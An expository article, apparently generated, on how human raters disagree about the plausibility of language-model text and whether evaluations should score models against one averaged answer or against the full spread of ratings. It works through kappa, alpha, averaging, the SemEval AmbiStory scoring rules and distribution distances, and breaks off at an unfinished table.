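# Rater disagreement about the plausibility of language-model text, and whether one ground truth can serve for evaluation

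## What a plausibility rating measures and how disagreement is counted

A plausibility rating is a person's judgement of how reasonable or likely a statement seems in its context. Researchers collect these ratings to evaluate language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text. A model may continue a story, answer a multiple-choice question about everyday life or explain a decision, and human raters judge whether the result makes sense. Raters often disagree, but most evaluations record one correct answer per item, called the gold label, which is usually the majority vote or the average. Reducing several ratings to one value is called aggregation.

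Aggregating ratings does little harm when the dissenting rater misread the sentence. It does more harm when two attentive raters disagree about what is likely, because the vote discards one of their views and a model whose judgments match that view gets a lower score. Much of the dispute over how to score models on plausibility comes from the difficulty of telling these two cases apart.

### What raters judge

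Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, explain plausibility by comparing eating a strawberry, eating a pebble and eating a skyscraper. The first two are plausible and the third is not. Hardly anyone eats pebbles, so plausibility covers more than what is typical or preferred. Eating a pebble is still less plausible than eating a strawberry, so plausibility comes in degrees. It also depends on context, since it reflects how little an event would surprise someone in the circumstances. For example, it is plausible that a human breathes, unless that human is dead. An event can also be likely in the world even if no one has written about it.

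A plausibility rating does not depend on whether the statement is true, so a rater can be sure of the rating while unsure of the fact. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who flips a coin. Readers should not conclude that the coin came up heads, but they can say with complete confidence that heads is plausible.

Plausibility and factual accuracy are still close enough that some researchers use one as a proxy for the other. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) do this in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a test of what language models know about the physical and social world. They reason that only a system with an accurate picture of the world could consistently tell scenarios that make sense from those that do not, however the wording varies. But a model might prefer "The fox chased the rabbit" to its reverse merely because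 the sentence is more common. To rule this out, EWoK puts the same sentence after two different contexts, so that familiarity with the sentence doesn't help a model tell the plausible case from the implausible one. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali, the statement that the piano is now on Ali's right is plausible after Ali turns left but implausible after Ali turns right.

Human ratings sometimes conflict with the labels a study assigns, and either can be wrong. Participants in Ivanova and colleagues' study often accepted a sequence in which a bakery is north of Chao, Chao turns around, and the bakery is then south of Chao. They were wrong, because compass directions do not change when a person turns. In another item, a cooler is inside a car and Chao cannot see it. The study labeled this plausible, but the raters' judgment was more reasonable, because a cooler is large and cars have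 windows. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that human ratings are valuable but do not replace ground-truth labels. That is surely right for the bakery, whose direction is a matter of geography. It is harder to say what, apart from people's opinions, could determine how plausible it is to eat a pebble.

Plausibility also differs from frequency in text. People seldom write about what everyone takes for granted, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that "a person breathing" is more plausible than "a person dying", but the second is likelier to appear in print. The thesis also cites Keller and Lapata (2003), who found that web frequency had a correlation of 0.6 with human plausibility ratings for common word pairs (1 would be a perfect match in ranking), but close to zero for rare pairs. Some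 plausible events have no written record, such as a man swallowing a paintball, an example from Wang, Durrett and Erk's *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (2018). The gap between plausibility and frequency matters especially for language models, because they learn from text, and it is one reason evaluators ask people for ratings instead of counting words.

Preference is different from plausibility. A rater who picks the better of two replies may be responding to tone, length or usefulness, and a perfectly plausible reply can lose on any of these. Agreement on such choices tends to be low. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports a value of 0.25 for preferences between replies, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Preference data can show that raters have lasting tastes, but not that they hold different views of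 what is likely.

### Scales and what they leave out

Several later studies borrowed or adapted Zhang and colleagues' five-point scale. Raters read a context and a further statement, then place the statement on the scale.

| Rating | Context | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5, very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
| 4, likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | A car is parked in the garage |
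| 3, plausible | Tom was accidentally shot by his teammate in the army | The teammate dies |
| 2, technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| 1, impossible | Some friends decided to go swimming in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

Zhang and colleagues asked how plausible it was that a statement was true during the situation described or shortly after it, because without a time limit nearly everything is possible in some imaginary world. Three workers rated each item, and the median became the gold label. In one item, John's goal was to learn to draw well, and the statement was that a person accomplishes the goal. The workers rated it 3, 3 and 4, so the dataset records a 3. A later user can't tell from that label whether the worker who chose 4 was careless or found John's success more plausible than the others did.

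Other studies use a slider. Eichel and Schulte im Walde's slider runs from 1 to 5 and starts in the middle, and raters had to move it, so nobody could answer "neither". A yes-or-no question is simpler. Wang and colleagues had five workers mark each of 3,062 events as physically plausible or implausible. This is quick, but the strawberry and the pebble both get a yes. Two raters may also disagree about the pebble only because they draw the line between plausible and implausible in different places.

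In a choice task, the rater picks the best of several options. Choice and rating tasks can give similar results. In a pilot for EWoK, human results from a five-point scale and a two-way choice had a correlation of 0.96. However, those items contrast a scenario that makes sense with one that does not, and the options in many benchmarks differ less sharply. Zhang and colleagues took an older test in which a system has to choose the more plausible of two outcomes, and asked people to rate each outcome separately. People rated most of the outcomes, including the "wrong" ones, as plausible or likely, and almost none as impossible. The right answer usually rated higher, so the test worked as its designers intended. But a gold label that marks one option correct and the other incorrect doesn't show that both may be plausible, one more than the other.

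Averages also lose information about how much raters disagree. Suppose five people rate one sentence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another sentence 1, 1, 3, 5, 5. Both sentences have a mean and a median of 3. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, is 0 for the first sentence. For the second, the squared distances from the mean are 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing by one less than the number of ratings gives 4, and the square root of that is 2. Everybody finds the first sentence middling, but only one person in five finds the second middling, and the other four are split between impossible and very likely. If the target is the mean, a model that rates both sentences 3 gets full marks on both.

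### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is much commoner than the other, since two people who say "plausible" to nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same overall proportion of yes and no answers but gave them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. For example, suppose two raters, A and B, judge 100 sentences.

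| | B: plausible | B: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| A: plausible | 60 | 15 |
| A: implausible | 10 | 15 |

A and B agree on 60 + 15 of the 100 sentences, so pₒ is 0.75. A says "plausible" 75% of the time and B 70%. By chance, they would both say "plausible" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the sentences and both say "implausible" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375, which means their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

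Kappa in this form handles two raters, and studies with more of them often report the average over pairs. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters, and with gaps where some people skipped some items. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives formulas for two categories. With n ratings in total, n₁ of them "plausible" and n₀ "implausible", Dₑ equals 2n₀n₁ / (n(n − 1)). Each item with m raters adds 2 × (its "plausible" ratings) × (its "implausible" ratings) / (m − 1) to a sum, and Dₒ is that sum divided by n. The table holds 200 ratings, 145 of one kind and 55 of the other, so Dₑ is about 0.401. Each of the 25 split sentences adds 2 to the sum, so Dₒ is 50 / 200, or 0.25. Alpha is then 0.376, practically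 the same as kappa. The two measures differ on longer scales, where alpha can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Plain kappa treats them alike, although a weighted version exists.

Both values depend on the mix of items as well as on the raters. If A and B still agreed on 75 sentences out of 100 but called about 85% of them plausible, kappa would drop to roughly 0.05. Alpha also drops when all the items deserve about the same rating. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) had two people score the coherence of justifications that models wrote for German claims. Alpha was −0.043, nominally worse than chance, even though 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. It was this low because the scores varied so little.

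For this reason, the usual verbal grades are somewhat suspect. Landis and Koch's popular 1977 scheme calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but they based these boundaries only on their own opinion. Zhang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.54 for their corpus. When *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) applied the same scale to the answer options of two benchmarks, alpha was 0.46 for one and 0.64 for the other. Agreement about plausibility in these studies is well above chance but far from complete, and it is hard to conclude much more from the coefficients alone.

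### Error or difference

A low agreement score does not distinguish raters' mistakes from real differences in judgment. An early study of machine-written arguments, *The workweek is the best time to start a family* (Gretz, Bilu and colleagues, 2020), illustrates this problem. It used GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones, to generate short claims on debate topics. Seven raters saw each claim without its topic and judged whether a human might plausibly make it, considering grammar, coherence and common sense. A claim counted as plausible if at least 70% of them said yes. The average kappa was 0.37, about the same as for A and B.

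Carelessness is not the obvious explanation for the kappa of 0.37 on plausibility, though some error may have contributed. The study used hidden test questions and removed the work of raters who got fewer than 75% of them right. Raters on the same platform, under similar checks, reached a much higher kappa of 0.81 when they judged whether a claim supported or opposed its topic. The comparison is imperfect, because these raters were shown the topic and judged only claims already rated plausible. The plausibility question also left room for interpretation, which could have lowered agreement. Gretz and colleagues' guidance lists the claim that "making blood donation free will help promote primary care" as implausible, because donating blood is voluntary and making it free makes no sense. An attentive rater could still have accepted the claim by taking "free" to mean free of charge for the patient,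 and another might have rejected it for its clumsy wording.

Raters still disagree about text from better models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each model reply. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the cases. They judged replies in a conversation rather than the plausibility of single claims, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but awkward machine prose is unlikely to be the only cause of disagreement.

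Common quality controls catch raters who click at random, but they can also exclude attentive people with unusual views. Zhang and colleagues admitted workers to their main task only if they reached a weighted kappa of 0.7 on trial items where earlier workers had agreed unanimously. Ivanova and colleagues excluded participants whose ratings had a correlation below 0.3 with those of others. The agreement a study reports after such filtering is agreement among the raters who remained. It is just as easy to mistake errors for legitimate disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, found that errors are often hidden among legitimate differences of reading, which researchers call human label variation. It also argues that even error-free labels would not agree perfectly.

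### Three parts of a rating

A simple model helps to keep the possibilities apart:

rating = item's average standing + this person's lasting difference + momentary error

The average standing is the average rating the population of raters would give. The lasting difference is how far this person's rating differs from that average and would differ again next week. Momentary error, or noise, is whatever the same person would not repeat, such as a slip of the mouse, a misread word, or fatigue by the two-hundredth item.

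The model simplifies one that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. The original model divides a label into the item's true value, the effect of the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies and situational noise. An item's average standing combines the first two, so it can differ from the true value. The bakery item, for example, has a high average standing but a false conclusion. Adding raters would make the estimate of that average more precise but would not bring it closer to the right answer.

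The lasting difference has two sources. One is a habit of rating everything high or low. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by language models captured the emotion of a sentence. The raters' personal averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and alpha was 0.014. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, and differences between models for 0.7%. Rating emojis is very different from rating plausibility, but people bring such habits to any five-point scale. As *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes about ratings of attractiveness, a person who gives high scores throughout may find more people attractive or may just use the top of the scale more freely. Likewise, a high average plausibility rating could reflect a belief that most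 things can happen or a loose sense of the word "likely".

The other source is specific to the item: a person finds a particular event more plausible than others do. This is cleaner evidence of a real difference of view, provided that the difference lasts. One round of ratings cannot show whether it does, because lasting differences between people are mixed with their momentary errors. The most direct way to separate the two is to have the same people rate the same items again on another occasion, since only momentary error makes one person's two ratings of an item differ.

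In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.87, and the correlation between different people's ratings was 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Correlations are unaffected by a person's general habit of rating high or low, so the gap between the two figures measures lasting differences in how people rate particular faces. Under the three-part model, about 37% of the variation in a typical person's dominance ratings is shared with other people, 25% is that person's own stable view, and the remaining 38% is momentary error. For gender, the shares are 79%, 8% and 13%. Less than half of the disagreement about dominance is therefore stable, which an evaluator could not have learned from a single round of ratings.

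Positions on how to score a language model differ over which parts of a rating belong in the evaluation target, the standard an output is scored against. The universalist approach scores every output against one answer that is supposed to hold for everyone. That answer may be the item's average standing or, for items like the bakery where the average is wrong, the fact itself. In both cases, lasting differences between people count as noise, as do momentary errors. The individualist approach scores an output against each person's judgement, so lasting differences become part of the correct answer and only momentary errors are noise. Chew and colleagues' framework allows for both a shared truth and individual truths, and includes a method for checking which fits a given task better.

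Two positions lie in between. One uses the distribution of ratings as the target, meaning the share of raters who chose each point on the scale. For the sentence with ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the target is 40% "impossible", 20% "plausible" and 40% "very likely", regardless of who gave which rating. The other uses the consensus of a named community, such as the speakers of a dialect or the members of a profession. This preserves the ways the group as a whole differs from other raters but averages out differences among its members.

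## The case for one answer per item

Universalists treat raters as imperfect instruments that all measure the same quantity. Five cheap thermometers in one room will show slightly different readings, but the room has one temperature, so the sensible response is to average the readings or buy a better thermometer. If plausibility works the same way, most disagreement comes from rater error rather than from the sentence itself.

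A single answer per item also has practical advantages. Readers can compare two systems tested a year apart because both are scored against the same answer key. Anyone can also check a fixed key item by item, which is how Ivanova and colleagues could spot their doubtful label for the cooler in the car. If an evaluation accepts every rater's answer as right for that rater, there are no such mistakes to find and no grounds for saying that people were wrong about the bakery.

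### Averaging, voting and weighting

Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel. If single ratings of an item typically lie one point from its average rating in the population, the mean of five ratings will typically lie about 0.45 points from it, and the mean of twenty about 0.22. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many people. Lasting differences between people cancel in the same way if the raters are a fair sample of the population. A universalist can therefore estimate the average without knowing whether a dissenter was careless or really held a different view.

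Majority voting applies the same idea to yes-or-no labels. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of choosing the right label, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is less accurate than a single rater. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, as could happen with a trick item like the bakery, the majority of five will be right only about 32% of the time.

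A plain vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the true labels and the raters' reliability together, and illustrated the method with anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The method starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a particular label is true. This separates a rater who calls too many things plausible from one who clicks at random. The method then recalculates the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

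For example, suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. A calls a sentence implausible, while B and C call it plausible. If the sentence is in fact implausible, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is plausible, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When both labels are equally common, the probability that the sentence is implausible is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though two of the three raters called it plausible.

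The method estimates each rater's reliability from the answers alone. This is reasonable when doctors assess patients, because a patient's condition doesn't depend on the doctors' opinions. If there is no such independent fact about plausibility, the method can't distinguish an attentive rater with unusual views from an unreliable one, and it will give both raters' answers little weight.

### Guidelines and task design

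Universalists can also try to prevent disagreement through the instructions they give raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own judgments, which invites differences. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply guidelines that fix one reading, whatever they personally think. Disagreement then means that a rater misapplied a rule or that the rule was unclear, and a project can fix both.

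Their main example was hate speech, but the distinction also applies to plausibility, where many tasks mix the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues prescribed the period during which a statement had to be true, then let raters decide how likely it was. A guideline for the claim about free blood donation could define "free" as meaning that the patient pays nothing. This would remove disagreement over the word's meaning, though raters might still disagree about whether the policy would help primary care.

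Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, trace noise to inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes. They recommend training raters on practice items, keeping tasks short so that people do not tire, and running a small pilot to see whether disagreements come from the instructions. This general advice is sound, but they did not measure agreement before and after following it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

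Their own case study suggests that preparing raters well does not guarantee agreement. Eighty crowd workers judged whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. All of them saw an example, did a practice question and passed an attention check, yet alpha was only 0.21. This was not a plausibility task, and some disagreement was likely because the researchers had chosen questions on which two automatic filters disagreed. Still, carelessness seems unlikely to explain such a low figure.

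Kraus and Kroll only partly support the universalist view. They expect a single true label for things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document. Where raters must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, as in identifying sexist language, they consider disagreement worth keeping. They also describe a middle group of tasks, such as saying what an unclear image shows, that guidelines can define well but that leave room for reasonable disagreement. Plausibility items are probably spread across this range. An item about a compass direction is close to the observable end, while one about John's chances of learning to draw well depends more on the rater's experience.

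Strict guidelines can also produce agreement that is worth little. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. A plausibility guideline could fail in the same way if raters consistently reproduced the opinion of whoever wrote it.

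### Four levels that people can tell apart

Some of the best evidence that people share a scale of plausibility comes from sentences written for psychology experiments. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had language models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, someone is catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field, which is meant to be clearly plausible for a goalie, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina.

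Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics each rated 120 such sentences. On a scale from 1 (most plausible) to 4 (least plausible), the four levels averaged 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. Each level differed reliably from the next, including the two middle levels, which fall on either side of the line between plausible and implausible.

The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.529 when only exact matches counted, and 0.806 when near misses received partial credit. Raters who disagreed usually chose neighboring levels, as people would if they were reading the same scale imprecisely. This supports the universalist view more directly than the average ratings do, because averages can be in the right order even when individuals differ widely.

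However, the study's design made agreement more likely. Baghel and colleagues built the sentences to differ in plausibility, which tends to raise kappa. The raters also came from one field of study and were probably more alike than the general public. Their ratings varied most for the somewhat implausible sentences, with a standard deviation of 1.03 on the four-point scale. An evaluator who scores ordinary model output will probably see many borderline cases like the hockey player and fewer easy ones like the ballerina.

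The study also tested LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters. If each item has one answer, a good judge could score thousands of outputs cheaply. GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, had an average kappa of 0.530 with the human raters, almost exactly the same as the raters' agreement with one another. With 95% confidence, its agreement was no more than 0.05 below the human level, a standard met by two of the six models.

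A judge that matches human agreement may still make as many errors as a human rater. If every sentence has a true level and raters err independently, a judge that always gave the true level would agree with the raters more than they agree with each other, because only one side of each comparison would contain errors. In the simplest case, where the levels are equally common and errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, its kappa would be the square root of theirs, or about 0.73. GPT-5.1's kappa is closer to what a ninth student would get than to that figure. On the somewhat implausible sentences, even the best judge was accurate only 57% of the time.

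### AmbiStory and its scoring

*AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) used harder material, collecting 19,049 ratings of short stories that each contain a word with two possible meanings. Raters read a story, saw one of the meanings, and rated its plausibility in the story from 1 to 5. At least five people rated each combination of story and meaning, and alpha was 0.506. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) gives an example in which John tells his girlfriend that he will give her a ring, and the story ends with his excitement about buying jewelry. The meaning "a characteristic sound" has a gold rating of 1.

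Raters can agree that a story is ambiguous, which helps the universalist because the ambiguity is then the one correct answer. In one story, Emma has had an overwhelming week, decides to do something about it, and takes three shots. Nothing in the story indicates whether the shots were drinks. Every rater gave the meaning "a small drink of liquor" a 3, the score for one of several equally plausible meanings.

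Raters also agreed on many other items, even though the stories were meant to be difficult. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) divides the 2,280 training items into 1,192 that raters consistently rated high or consistently rated low, and 1,088 on which they disagreed substantially.

Better task design might have removed some of this disagreement. Raters saw only one meaning at a time and had to think of the alternatives themselves, and Gehring and Roth suspect that some forgot the rarer ones. Ratings varied most for "identities", whose definitions were abstract and mathematical. However, the spread of ratings did not differ significantly between stories with and without a final sentence pointing to one meaning, although the researchers had expected such a sentence to increase agreement.

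SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing systems, used AmbiStory for a task in 2026. The organizers question the common assumption that a word has one correct meaning in context, yet they score systems against one number per item, the mean rating. The final score is the average of two measures:

- **Correlation:** how closely the system's ranking of the items matches their ranking by mean human rating.
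- **Accuracy within one standard deviation:** the share of predictions that lie no further from the mean than the standard deviation of that item's ratings. If the standard deviation is below 1, the system is still allowed a full point.

Islam and Erana (2026), whose own system came fourth, report in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* that the winning team, SRCB, reached an accuracy of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.86. Gehring and Roth had estimated an upper limit for humans of 0.892 for accuracy and 0.834 for correlation by scoring each rater against the others in the same group and keeping the best rater from every group. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because their targets were means of fewer ratings. Even so, the best system predicts average opinion at least about as well as the best individual raters do.

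Averaging also improves models' scores. Islam and Erana's best single model had a final score of 0.81 on the development data, while the average of ten models, each given three different prompts, scored 0.89. Even the average of their three weakest models scored about as well as the best single model.

The accuracy figures look less impressive beside simple baselines. Random guessing gets 45.4% of items right, and always answering 4 gets 55.8%. These baselines score so well partly because the rule becomes more lenient as raters disagree more. The table shows which whole-number answers count as correct for three sets of ratings, assuming the standard deviation is calculated as in the earlier example and answers exactly on the limit pass.

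| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 2.19 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

No system can get the second item wrong, because the standard deviation formula divides by one less than the number of ratings. Dividing by the number of ratings would give a standard deviation of 1.79, and the answers 1 and 5 would fail. With either formula, the answer 5 fails on the third item although two of the five raters chose it, while 2, 3 and 4 pass although nobody chose them.

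Contested items make up a large part of the test. Wu and colleagues counted 420 of the 930 items with a standard deviation of at least 1, and Islam and Erana found that 17–18% of items received both a 1 and a 5. In Wu and colleagues' error analysis, predictions missed the mean by 0.96 points on average on the 420 contested items and by 0.77 points on the rest. The contested items were therefore harder to predict, but the accuracy rule also allowed larger errors on them.

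The correlation partly offsets this leniency, since a system that guesses haphazardly on contested items will tend to rank them wrongly. But the correlation also uses only the mean rating, so it doesn't reflect how much the raters disagreed.

### When the average is nobody's view

The main objection to a single answer is that an average can describe a view nobody holds. When the ratings are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, three people think the proposed meaning is impossible and two think it is the only possible one. The mean is 2.6, so a system passes if it answers 3. But a 3 means that the proposed meaning is about as plausible as the alternatives, and all five raters disagree with that.

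One reply is that the mean is a compromise and doesn't have to be anyone's opinion. With ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, an answer of 3 is an average of 1.6 points from the raters, compared with 2 points for an answer of 1 or 5. This is a good defense if small errors are better than large ones. It is weaker if only exact agreement matters, because 3 matches one rater while 1 and 5 each match two.

Universalists can also attribute disagreement to the item. If attentive people read a story in opposite ways, its author can rewrite it or an evaluator can leave it out. Kraus and Kroll describe a common version of this policy, in which researchers treat low agreement as a sign that an item is hard and remove the hardest items or test them separately. But dropping every AmbiStory test item with a standard deviation of 1 or more would remove 45% of the test, and evaluators would learn little from the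 rest about how systems handle the cases that divide people.

The most practical argument for a single answer is that somebody often has to make one decision for everyone. In Kraus and Kroll's case study, a company had to choose between two filters that block unsuitable questions to a chatbot. The stricter filter flagged 988 questions that the other let through. The researchers averaged the human ratings of 50 disputed questions. Most of the averages leaned towards the question needing a subjective or value-based answer, so the researchers recommended the stricter filter. The company could use the averages even though the raters agreed little. This justifies averaging as a way to reach a decision, but it doesn't show that the outvoted raters were wrong.

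Whether most disagreement is error is partly an empirical question. If it is, disagreement should shrink when raters are careful and the instructions are clear, and answer keys should match what people say when asked again. The universalist view would be hard to defend if many keys didn't match, or if careful raters kept splitting into two camps over the same items.

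## The case for scoring against the full spread of ratings

An evaluator can check how closely a model's answers match the share of people who chose each rating, instead of reducing an item's ratings to one number. Researchers call these shares a soft label, and the single answer from a vote a hard label. Some people defend soft labels because they want an accurate description of human judgement, and others because they want minority views to count.

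### From noise to an end in itself

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, developed the idea while collecting labels for medical texts. They asked crowd workers which relation each sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers said the agents caused the disease, and others called it a side effect. The official definitions separate the two relations, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the sentence had no single correct label.

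Their method scores each relation by dividing its number of votes by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts. For one sentence, eight votes went to one relation, two to another and one each to three more, so the leading relation scored 8 / √71, or 0.95. Unanimous votes give a score of 1, and a low score for the leading relation suggests that the sentence is unclear. Workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one in which a wartime shortage of antibiotics leads people to use DDT against the insects that carry typhus, because readers have to infer that antibiotics treat the disease.

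Aroyo and Welty also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. This goes too far, since the bakery in the earlier example stays north of Chao however many raters think otherwise. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that some sentences have several reasonable readings. They also gave unclear sentences less weight in evaluation, whereas most later supporters of soft labels use a distributional target, which requires a model to reproduce the split on those sentences too.

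*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its current name, "human label variation". Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. A majority vote makes sense for a question like the capital of Italy, but less sense when raters must decide whether a friend who is asked if everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no. Plank pointed out that many researchers trained models on the spread of human labels but still tested them against one label per item, and urged them to publish every rater's labels and test against the spread as well. More recently, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and called it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

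Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe three attitudes to variation. Researchers first treated it as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models. Xu and colleagues recommend a third attitude, which treats variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because they see it as an expression of the plurality of human values. They would keep the spread even if it stopped being useful, whereas someone who valued it only as a signal would have no reason to.

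### A description of people or a place for minorities

The descriptive argument is clearest in Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They distinguish a human-level system, which does as well as people, from a human-like one, which also shares people's errors, doubts and range of answers. Anyone who claims that a system is human-like needs to know how human answers vary, whatever they think of minority opinions. Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for testing such claims:

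- Use answers from actual people as the standard.
- Compare a model of a population with the distribution of that population's answers.
- Measure how strongly each person leans towards an answer and how sure they are.
- Base the test on a theory of the ability it is supposed to measure.
- Use rich, natural tasks, including ambiguous ones.

They do not extend this advice to work such as proving theorems, where a correct answer exists and copying human mistakes could do harm.

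The recommendation about individual certainty addresses a weakness of soft labels, which don't show how confident each rater was. People saw different colors in The Dress, a famous photograph, and their pooled answers look like uncertainty even though each person is sure. A 50/50 split on a yes-or-no plausibility question could likewise come from two confident groups or from people who are all guessing. Ying and colleagues had 117 people judge items from existing tests, using one slider for the judgement and another for confidence. People were often confident in middling ratings, and on some items about irony and fantasy their ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, again with high confidence.

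The moral argument assumes that a minority's view deserves a place, which no measurement of human judgement can establish. Xu and colleagues make it mainly about preference data, where raters say which reply is more helpful or less harmful and their values plainly matter. It applies less directly to plausibility, since judging whether the ocean is carbonated doesn't involve anyone's values. But people's sense of what is likely comes partly from experience, and a majority vote can mark an event as implausible when it is ordinary in the lives of the outvoted raters. The moral argument has some force in such cases.

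The descriptive argument justifies measuring the split in opinion accurately, but a developer needs further reasons to make a system's answers match it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on plural values, separates learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. If answers match the split, a view held by 10% of people gets a tenth of the answers. Someone worried about minorities might want to give it more, while someone who thinks the view is mistaken might want to give it none.

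### Measuring the distance between two spreads

Scoring against a spread requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let *pᵢ* be the share of people who chose rating *i*, and *qᵢ* the share of the system's answers that were *i*. Total variation distance is the simplest measure:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance is the share of the system's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Suppose 40% of people rate a text 1, 20% rate it 3 and 40% rate it 5, while a system always answers 3. The differences across the five ratings are 0.4, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 1.6, and the distance is half of that, 0.8. The system matches the mean rating exactly, but four fifths of its answers would have to change to match the spread. A system that reproduces the spread has a distance of 0.

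Cross-entropy measures how much probability the system gives to the ratings people actually chose:

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The penalty grows as the system gives less probability to a rating that people use, and becomes infinite if it gives none. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the human ratings, which measures how spread out they are and is 1.52 in this example. The difference between the cross-entropy and this minimum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

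Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no rating in common. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

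None of these three measures accounts for the order of the ratings, so a 2 is as wrong as a 5 when the person chose 1. The Wasserstein distance, which Xu and colleagues and Ying and colleagues mention as an option, does. It is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move for one spread to match the other. The table compares five systems with the 40/0/20/0/40 split.

| System's answers | Mean | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein |
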